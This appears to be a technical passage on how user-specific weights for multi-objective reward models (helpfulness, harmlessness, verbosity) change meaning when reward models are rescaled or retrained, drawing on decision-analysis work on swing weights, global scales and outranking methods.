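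The search had little basis for dividing weight between helpfulness and correctness, because annotators' ratings of the two correlate at 0.943. If we apply each model's helpfulness and correctness weights to ratings with that correlation, the two scores correlate at 0.999, so even a large difference in the weights barely changes the ranking. The two models may also spread their predictions differently, but the model cards don't list the spreads, so we can't tell whether the weights differ because of scale or by chance in the search.

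Even one model, the 70-billion-parameter one, came with two sets of weights. When Wang, Dong and colleagues used it to pick training examples for a language model, they kept the same weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but dropped those on complexity and verbosity. A developer who found "0.65, 0.8, 0.45" in a configuration file would need to know which use the weights were for.

### When a scale factor isn't enough

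If the new scores are a curved function of the old ones, the derivative rule gives each user a different correction. The developer can instead fit the curve and use its inverse to convert new scores back to the old scale, leaving the weights unchanged. Like the log-sigmoid transformation, this conversion requires a reference response for every prompt.

An attribute's meaning can change even when its name and scale stay the same. The HelpSteer2 ratings replaced an earlier set, HelpSteer, and kept its five attributes and range. But HelpSteer2 had at least three annotators per response instead of one, and its responses were about three times as long. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, and the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50.

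SteerLM, NVIDIA's method for requesting responses with given attribute scores, had used 4 as its default for both complexity and verbosity. After the change of data, Wang, Dong and colleagues got better responses with 2 for both. A target is a specific score, so a system that stores targets has to correct for shifts as well as changes in scale. Weights need only the scale correction because they apply to differences between scores.

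In other cases, a user's old weights can't be converted because the new reward model doesn't score the same attributes separately. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* returns one overall score instead of five, so a weight on verbosity has no verbosity score to multiply. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also gives a single score, and a response that scores −15 is as likely to be chosen as rejected.

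The language model can change too. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a language model in three rounds, with new reward models for helpfulness and harm in each, and the share of harmful responses on its test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent. To compare the rounds, the researchers trained another pair of reward models on a balanced sample of data from all three rounds. Using the same pair to score every round shows whether the language model's behaviour has changed or only the scores have.

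A correct conversion keeps the exchange rate, but it doesn't keep the trade-off point if the new language model has a different Pareto front. On the quarter circle from the earlier example, equal weights select rewards of 0.71 and 0.71. If a better language model can reach twice as much of reward 2 at every level of reward 1, equal weights select 0.45 and 1.79. Reward 1 falls by more than a third, although the weights and units are the same. Keeping reward 1 at 0.71 would require weights of 0.67 and 0.33, which select rewards of 0.71 and 1.41.

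How to carry weights over depends on how the user set them. If the weights were inferred from choices between pairs of responses, the user expressed an exchange rate between the rewards, and the developer should keep it. If the user moved a slider until the answers seemed right, they were reacting to a particular Pareto front, and the developer should let them adjust the slider again.

### Aligning relearned reward functions

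When a system learns its reward functions from many users' choices, retraining can replace all of them with mixtures of the old ones. Each new function then has no single old counterpart, so a developer can't convert the weights by rescaling each one. But the two sets may still be able to express the same preferences, and a developer can compare their scores on the same examples to find out how.

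The developer scores the same pairs of responses with both sets. Let Φ_old and Φ_new be tables of the score differences, with a row for each pair and a column for each function. Least squares then finds the matrix M that makes Φ_new·M as close as possible to Φ_old. A user's old score differences are Φ_old·λ, which is approximately Φ_new·M·λ, so the new weights are:

λ_new = M·λ_old

In the earlier example, the total t = h + s replaced harmlessness s. Fitting gives s = t − h, so weights of 0.3 on h and 0.7 on s become −0.4 on h and 0.7 on t. If each function keeps its meaning and only its scale changes, M is diagonal and the formula reduces to dividing each weight by a_i.

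Alignment can't supply a quality that the new reward functions don't measure. Suppose a user gives equal weight to helpfulness and humour, which are independent and have the same variance. The new set still measures helpfulness, but it has a function for informality instead of humour. Informality has the same variance as humour, correlates with it at 0.6 and is unrelated to helpfulness. The fit uses informality as a substitute for humour and reproduces 68 per cent of the variance in this user's old scores. For a user who cares only about helpfulness, it reproduces 100 per cent. An average over users would hide this difference, so the developer should calculate the fit for each user separately.

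Alignment also cannot add information about a user's preferences that the old weights lacked. If the new set adds a humour function, its converted weight will only help reproduce the old scores, even if the user loves jokes. Bose and colleagues allow no negative weights, so forcing −0.4 and 0.7 into their form would change the user's preference. Cai and colleagues train the shared starting weights together with the base functions, so after retraining, a new user should start from the updated starting weights.

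Refitting avoids most of these problems. The developer scores the user's recorded pairs with the new functions and fits the weights again, without asking the user anything. Shenfeld and colleagues need only 10 to 20 choices for this, but pairs selected to be informative about the old functions may leave the weights on the new ones uncertain. A sensible compromise is to penalize distance from the converted weights when refitting, so that the old estimate guides the new weights where the choices don't determine them.

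If the developer has deleted the user's choices, the old system can label examples in the user's place. Chen and colleagues did this with whole language models. They had the old personalized model label stored film descriptions, then trained an adapter for the new model to reproduce those labels. The new model matched the old one's accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's real tags. An adapter has millions of parameters and a weight vector has a handful, so these figures don't apply directly to weight vectors. The method also reproduces the old system's mistakes, including any error in the old weights.

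### Comparing one user with another

The same problem arises with a single reward model if each user's scores are normalized separately. Suppose Ana and Ben both value h + 2s, so a point of harmlessness is worth two points of helpfulness to both. Helpfulness scores have a spread of 1 on each person's prompts. Harmlessness scores have a spread of 0.2 on Ana's prompts, because she mostly asks for recipes, and 1 on Ben's, because he asks about medicines.

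If the developer standardizes each person's scores separately, every coefficient is multiplied by that person's own spread:

| User | Preference in raw points | Coefficients after standardizing | Weights that sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | h + 2s | 1 and 0.4 | 0.71, 0.29 |
| Ben | h + 2s | 1 and 2 | 0.33, 0.67 |

A clustering program would put Ana with people who care mainly about helpfulness and Ben with people who care mainly about harmlessness, but it would be sorting them by what they ask about. It could also group people who disagree. For example, a third person with prompts like Ana's who values h + 10s would get the same weights as Ben.

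Averaging Ana's and Ben's weights, which gives 0.52 and 0.48, makes matters worse. Both users wanted a point of harmlessness to be worth 2 points of helpfulness, but with the averaged weights it is worth 0.9 points on Ben's standardized scores and 4.5 on Ana's.

The developer should therefore express everyone's weights in the same units before comparing them. Dividing Ana's weights by her spreads gives 0.71 and 1.43, or 0.33 and 0.67 when rescaled to sum to 1. These match Ben's weights, which need no conversion because his spreads are both 1. Using the same reference sample and divisors for all users from the start also makes their weights comparable.

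Even when all users' weights are in the same units, the arbitrary choice of units can affect their average. Consider two users with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, an exchange rate of one to one. If the numbers for the second reward triple, converting each user's weights, rescaling them to sum to one and then averaging gives 0.68 and 0.32. In the old units, a point of the second reward is now worth 1.4 points of the first. Averaging the logarithms of the exchange rates instead gives one to one in the old units in both cases. Distances between users' logarithms, which can be used for clustering, also stay the same when the units change. This method works only when all the weights are positive.

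Before comparing users, the developer also has to remove differences in how consistently they choose and account for uncertainty in their estimated weights. Harmlessness varies a fifth as much on Ana's prompts as on Ben's, so with the same number of answers, her raw coefficient on harmlessness is about five times less precise than his. Two users may end up in different clusters only because one of them never faced a real conflict between the rewards.

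### What to store with the weights

A company that stores only "0.7 helpfulness, 0.3 harmlessness" can't carry out any of these conversions. A more useful record contains:

| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The user's choices, with the prompt and both responses | Refitting with any later reward model |
| The exact versions of the reward models and the language model, and β | Knowing when a conversion is necessary |
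| The old models' scores for those responses and for a shared sample | Calculating scale factors or M after the old models are gone |
| The normalization constants and the reference sample | Returning to raw points, and comparing users |
| The fitted coefficients before rescaling, with their uncertainty | Separating trade-offs from consistency |
| A few pairs of responses that the user finds about equally good | Reading the exchange rate, and recovering it |

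The choices are the most valuable item and also the most private. Chen and colleagues point out that keeping people's labels for future retraining conflicts with data minimization, the principle of storing no more personal data than necessary. Their alternative, keeping only the inputs, reduces the personal data stored but doesn't eliminate it, because the adapter retains information from the labels.

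Pairs of responses that the user finds equally good take little space to store and don't depend on any reward model's units. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the user should be indifferent when one response leads by 1.5 points on helpfulness and trails by 3.5 on harmlessness. The replacement models in the worked example would score those gaps as 3.0 and 1.75. For the responses to tie under these models, the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the harmlessness weight must be 1.75 to 3.0, which gives weights of 0.37 and 0.63, the same as the conversion. One pair isn't enough, because any score may be off, but a dozen would give a fair estimate. The pairs can all come from public prompts, so the company can keep them after it deletes the user's conversations.

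## Whether a weight can be read as an importance rating

Converting the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.37 and 0.63 kept the user's trade-offs the same, but someone who reads weights as importance ratings would conclude that the user's priority had changed from helpfulness to harmlessness. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with conflicting qualities, have argued about this reading for decades. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job-seeker who cares most about a high salary but would still refuse a job that pays 10 Finnish marks more and is otherwise worse. Salary does matter most to this person, but that doesn't determine how much extra pay would make up for a worse job.

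Analysts have defined the importance of a criterion, such as salary, in several precise ways. Its weight can be the value of a particular change in salary, the number of votes salary gets when criteria conflict, or the share of the differences in overall scores that salary accounts for. The same person's weight for salary can differ across these definitions.

### The value of a swing

In additive value theory, the value of an option is a weighted sum, which Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, write as:

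v(x₁, …, x_n) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λ_n v_n(x_n)

Each function v_i converts the level of one quality into a number from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights λ_i sum to 1. If quality i goes from worst to best and everything else stays the same, the total rises by λ_i. The weight is therefore a scaling constant for that change, and analysts call it a swing weight.

Suppose a user values h + 2s, where h is helpfulness and s is harmlessness. To get the swing weights, we multiply each coefficient by the range of its reward and rescale the results to sum to one:

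| Range of h | Range of s | Value of the full swing in h | Value of the full swing in s | Swing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 point | 10 | 2 | 0.83, 0.17 |
| 10 points | 10 points | 10 | 20 | 0.33, 0.67 |

One point of harmlessness is worth two points of helpfulness in both rows. The weight on harmlessness is four times larger in the second row because the responses there differ more in harmlessness.

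Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, argue that the question of how much someone prefers one measure to another is inadequately defined. An analyst can instead ask the user to imagine a response that is at its worst on every quality, and to pick the quality they would most like to raise to its best level. The swing from worst to best on that quality gets 100 points, and the user rates the other swings against it. Our user would give helpfulness 100 and harmlessness 20 in the first row, but harmlessness 100 and helpfulness 50 in the second. Parnell and Trainor report that students say they understand swing weights but then go back to rating importance when the measures are familiar.

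When a method normalizes each prompt's rewards separately, the exchange rate set by fixed weights changes with the rewards' relative ranges. Suppose a developer stores this user's weights as 0.33 for helpfulness and 0.67 for harmlessness, and rescales both rewards to run from 0 to 1 within each prompt. When both rewards range over 10 points, one point of harmlessness offsets 2 points of helpfulness, as the user wants. When harmlessness ranges over only 1 point, one point of it offsets 20 points of helpfulness. A response that leads by 10 points on helpfulness and trails by 1 on harmlessness is then better for this user by 8 points of helpfulness, but it scores 0.33 against the other response's 0.67. GDPO's division by each prompt's standard deviation has the same effect, as in the drug-dose and recipe example. To keep the user's exchange rate, the developer would have to multiply each weight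 by that reward's range on the prompt, which would undo the normalization.

### Local ranges and fixed anchors

These examples use local ranges, which come from the options at hand. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, recommends global scales, whose end points come from the decision-maker's experience, aspirations or imagination. He considers three televisions that cost $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200. On a local scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest scores 10 and the most expensive scores 0. On a global scale where the buyer gives $4,000 a 10 and $6,000 a 0, those two televisions score 4.75 and 4.0.

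Monat uses a choice between two cars to show the danger of local scales. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Cavalier costs $15,900 and the Accord $16,100, and the Accord is better on everything else. Local scaling stretches the $200 difference over the full ten points, so the Cavalier wins with a score of 7.0. The remedy is to multiply each weight by r/R, where r is the local range and R is the range the buyer had in mind, and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. This lowers the weight on price to 0.18, and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

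People seldom correct their weights this far. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments in which direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range, while swing weights and trade-off weights responded less than the theory requires. On an index where 1 is full correction, Monat gives Fischer's results as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. A buyer who corrected by 0.62 would still choose the Cavalier, by 5.07 to 4.94.

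Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to correct their ratings for the range, and should combine global scales with plain importance ratings. Swing weights do work on a global scale. Monat doubts this because they seem to account for the range twice, but the two steps cancel. Normalization divides the score by R, and the swing weight multiplies it by the value of a change of size R. Plain ratings would give the right answer only if the person had in mind the same end points as the analyst. That may be likely for car prices, but few users know what range a harmlessness score covers.

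Global anchors solve the problem of changing ranges because they make the weights refer to the same change on every prompt. Paruolo and colleagues make a similar point about annual indices. Fixed end points allow comparisons between editions, but standardizing each edition with its own mean and standard deviation does not if those statistics change.

For reward models, the anchors could be responses. A developer would choose two responses to the same prompt that clearly differ in harmlessness, then divide all harmlessness scores by the gap between their scores. If a new model doubles every score, it also doubles this gap, so the weight keeps its meaning. Using several pairs would be safer, since any single gap contains error.

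### Weights as voting power

When people say that harmlessness matters more to them than helpfulness, they usually have no range in mind. One school of decision analysis accepts such statements as they are and changes the rule for combining criteria. Its outranking methods compare options two at a time and count the criteria in favour of each. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) describes a family of these methods that dates from the 1960s. To test whether option a is at least as good as option b, the analyst adds up the weights of the criteria that support the claim and checks whether the sum reaches a required majority.

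Figueira and colleagues give an example with four criteria, each with a weight of 0.25:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| a₂ | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

The weighted sum narrowly favours a₁. In the outranking method, an option that trails by up to 1 point on a criterion still gets that criterion's full weight, which is 0.25 here. The share it gets falls as the deficit grows and reaches zero at 2 points. Option a₁ gets the full weight on the first three criteria and nothing on the fourth, for a total of 0.75. Option a₂ gets the full weight on the last two and 0.2 on each of the first two, where it trails by 1.2 points. Its total is 0.9, although the paper prints it as 0.8. If the required majority is 0.8, only a₂ passes, so it is the preferred option. An analyst can also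 add a veto threshold. If it were 3 points, a₁'s deficit of 3.1 on the fourth criterion would disqualify it regardless of its total.

Voting weights come from different questions too. In *Determining the weights of criteria in the ELECTRE type methods*, Figueira and Roy (2002) give people a card for each criterion and ask them to lay the cards out from least to most important, adding blank cards where the gap in importance is larger. They then ask how many times more important the last criterion is than the first. Suppose a user lays out style, helpfulness, a blank card and harmlessness, and answers "four times". Helpfulness is one step above style, and the blank card puts harmlessness two steps above helpfulness. These three steps cover the difference between 1 and 4, so each is worth 1, and the weights are 1, 2 and 4. The user never sees a score, and Figueira and Roy call these weights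 intrinsic because they don't depend on a scale's range or unit.

Putting such weights into a weighted sum would make them depend on the units of the scores, which the user never agreed to. If the 0.7 and 0.3 for the locked-door answers are treated as votes, the detailed answer wins by 0.7 to 0.3, even if every harmlessness score doubles. In a weighted sum, the same doubling makes the cautious answer win, as it did when the company replaced its harmlessness model. The user with the cards could have the same problem. If helpfulness scores typically differ by 3 points and harmlessness scores by 1, weights of 2 and 4 make typical differences worth 6 and 4, so helpfulness has more influence even though the user ranked harmlessness first. Figueira and Roy raise this objection to the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular decision method in which users rate importance without reference to any scale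 and their ratings then go into a weighted sum.

Outranking also depends on units, because its thresholds for ties and vetoes are in points. If a reward's scores double, its thresholds have to double as well. The weights also have little effect when there are only two rewards. Without thresholds, the reward with more than half the votes decides every conflict, so weights of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect. Figueira and colleagues consider outranking methods better suited to problems with more than five criteria.

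A developer also can't simply replace the weighted sum with an outranking rule in RLHF, since the KL-penalized objective needs a score for each response. Suppose three rewards have equal votes and rank three responses as follows:

| Reward | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Harmlessness | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

When A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, the preferences run in a circle. Morton (2017) explains in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that no set of scores can represent such preferences, because each score would have to be higher than the next all the way round. Figueira and colleagues don't consider such circles a defect in themselves, but they accept that their methods are unsuitable when every option needs a score.

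The outranking school has also tried to define importance. Mousseau, in *Eliciting Information Concerning the Relative Importance of Criteria*, points out that we can test the claim "this person prefers b to a" by offering the choice, but that no similar test exists for "this criterion is more important". We can, however, observe how the person resolves conflicts between criteria. The importance of harmlessness then consists of all the cases in which a preference on harmlessness leads to the same preference overall, or at least rules out the opposite one. Roy and Mousseau (1996) defined this idea formally in *A theoretical framework for analysing the notion of relative importance of criteria*. A single number can summarize all these cases only crudely, and Mousseau concludes, as the value theorists do, that the number is meaningless until someone specifies the rule that will use it.

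Researchers disagree about whether there is a true weight to find. Mousseau contrasts a descriptive view, in which preferences exist before the analyst asks about them, with a constructive view, in which the questions help form those preferences and the weights are working hypotheses. Estimating weights from a user's choices fits the descriptive view most naturally. A person who moves a slider until the answers seem right may be constructing a preference as they go, and might choose a different setting next week without having changed any deeper priority.

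### Importance as a share of the variation

A further reading ignores what anyone wants and looks at what drives the totals. Paruolo and colleagues measure this with the correlation ratio, which they take from the statistician Karl Pearson:

S_i = V(E(y | x_i)) / V(y)

Here y is the total score, V is the variance, and E(y | x_i) is the average total among items with a given score x_i on variable i. S_i is the share of the variance in y that would disappear, on average, if x_i were fixed. When the relation between x_i and y is linear, S_i is the square of their correlation.

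In one of the paper's examples, a university dean adds up scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. The three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications then account for 78 per cent of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for 11 per cent each. (The paper prints 1.6 per cent for these two, but the shares of uncorrelated variables must add up to 100.) Standardizing the scores makes the shares equal, but if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the shares become 23 per cent for publications and 66 per cent for each of the others. These add up to more than 100 because correlated variables share some of the variance.

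The dean may not be able to fix this by changing the weights. Suppose two standardized rewards correlate at 0.7 and a developer wants the first to account for four times as much of the variance in the total as the second. Even if the first reward gets all the weight, it accounts for all of the variance and the second still accounts for 0.7², or 49 per cent, so the ratio can't exceed about two to one. Paruolo and colleagues found that correlations made the stated importance unattainable for most of the indices they studied, at least with non-negative weights that sum to one.

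A reward component with a positive weight can also account for a large share of the variance in the total while being negatively correlated with it. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal spreads and correlate at −0.8, because detailed answers tend to be riskier. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, harmlessness accounts for 46 per cent of the variance in the total. But its correlation with the total is −0.68, so responses with higher totals tend to be less harmless, and it would be wrong to read the 46 per cent as a measure of how strongly the total favours harmlessness.

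These shares also change with the responses. For the user who values h + 2s, if the two rewards are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, harmlessness accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. If training then makes the responses uniformly safer and the standard deviation of harmlessness falls to 0.2, its share falls to 14 per cent, although the user cares about it as much as before.

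Statisticians have long argued over the same issue with standardized regression coefficients. An ordinary coefficient is the expected change in an outcome for a one-unit increase in a predictor. Standardizing multiplies it by the predictor's standard deviation and divides it by the outcome's. Defenders say this lets researchers compare predictors measured in different units. Critics reply that the same effect gets a larger coefficient in a population where the predictor varies more. For a weighted sum, the standardized coefficient is w_iσ_i/σ, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total. In the example, it falls from 0.89 to 0.37 when the responses become safer.

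An auditor can use such a number to detect when one reward dominates the others in the responses the model currently writes, though the critics are right that it doesn't describe a preference. An auditor who reports the number has to say which responses it was computed from.

### What a stable reading requires

Someone can read a weight as an importance rating, and expect it to mean the same thing next year, if these conditions hold:

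- **Fixed anchors.** The weight refers to a change between two levels that stay the same for all prompts.
- **Fixed reward meaning.** The reward model stays the same, or its replacement measures the same quality and the developer rescores the anchors.
- **Approximately linear value.** One more point is worth about as much at the bottom of the range as at the top.
- **Independence between qualities.** The value of a gain in one quality doesn't depend on the level of another.
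- **A stated population.** Anyone who quotes the weight says which prompts and responses the anchors represent.

Linearity matters because a weighted sum of raw rewards omits value theory's functions v_i, which can be curved. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness both range over 10 points, and moving harmlessness from the bottom of its range to the top is worth 20 points of helpfulness. If the user mainly wants to avoid dangerous answers, the first five points of harmlessness might be worth 18 points of helpfulness and the last five only 2. Each point of harmlessness is then worth 3.6 points of helpfulness in the lower half and 0.4 in the upper half. The swing weights are still 0.33 and 0.67, but they imply an exchange rate of 2, which is wrong in both halves.

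Measuring the curves one attribute at a time can introduce another error. Smith and Dyer imagine a patient who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a factor for consumption. An analyst asks which quality level is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1.0. The patient answers 0.6, which is right for the product. But a sum that ranks lives the same way must add the logarithms of these factors, and on a logarithmic scale the halfway point is 0.447. An analyst who builds a weighted sum from answers like 0.6 can therefore rank the options wrongly. A developer who asks users to rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and then adds the ratings, takes the same risk.

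Applying a curve to each score cannot fix every failure of independence. Morton describes a house buyer who values extra space in a cheap house, because there is money left for parties, but dislikes it in an expensive one, where it only means more cleaning. Similarly, detail can improve an answer about repairing a bicycle but make an answer about building a weapon worse, so no single positive weight on detail is right for both.

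Even when these conditions hold, a user may not have meant the numbers as ratios. Pöyhönen suggests, based on her experiments, that people often give numbers that reflect only the order of their preferences. Someone who sets a slider to 0.7 may mean only that this quality matters more than the other one. She also discusses evidence that a quality tends to get more total weight when an analyst splits it into parts. A user who sees separate sliders for "avoids dangerous advice" and "avoids offensive language" might therefore give harmlessness more total weight than a user who sees a single harmlessness slider.

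### Exchange rates in concrete units

Suppose a user would accept 150 extra words in a response to avoid one factual error. The weights that express this trade-off depend on how the developer measures length:

| Unit of length | Penalty per unit of length | Penalty per error | Weights that sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1 | 150 | 0.007, 0.993 |
| Characters, at six per word | 0.167 | 150 | 0.001, 0.999 |
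| Pages of 300 words | 300 | 150 | 0.67, 0.33 |

In the first two rows the user seems to care about almost nothing except accuracy, and in the last row length seems twice as important as accuracy. But all three sets of weights rank every pair of responses the same way. Figueira and Roy warn that changing a unit can reverse the order of two weights in a weighted sum, so they attach no significance to which weight is larger.

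The exchange rate still holds when the developer changes the unit of length, because it includes its units and the number changes with them. One error is worth 150 words, 900 characters or half a page, which are all the same amount of text. Bare weights don't include their units, so the record doesn't show when a unit has changed.

A rate such as "two points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness" becomes equally concrete only with the pairs of responses or annotator percentages described earlier. Even a concrete rate may not hold across the whole range. For example, a user who would read 150 extra words to avoid one error may not read 1,500 to avoid ten.

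A partly specified exchange rate can rule out options. Unlike the voting approach, *Relative importance of criteria* (1997) uses similar quantitative information to narrow the candidates to part of the Pareto front. In the earlier table of six policies, Q has half a point less helpfulness than P and 1.5 points more harmlessness. A user who would give up at least half a point of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness can therefore discard P without settling on any weights.

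A developer who knows the full exchange rate can also work out the other kinds of importance. Multiplying each coefficient by its reward's range over a set of responses gives the swing weights for those responses. Multiplying by the standard deviations and accounting for the correlations gives each reward's share of the variation. The developer needs the original ranges or spreads to convert a swing weight or a share back to the exchange rate.
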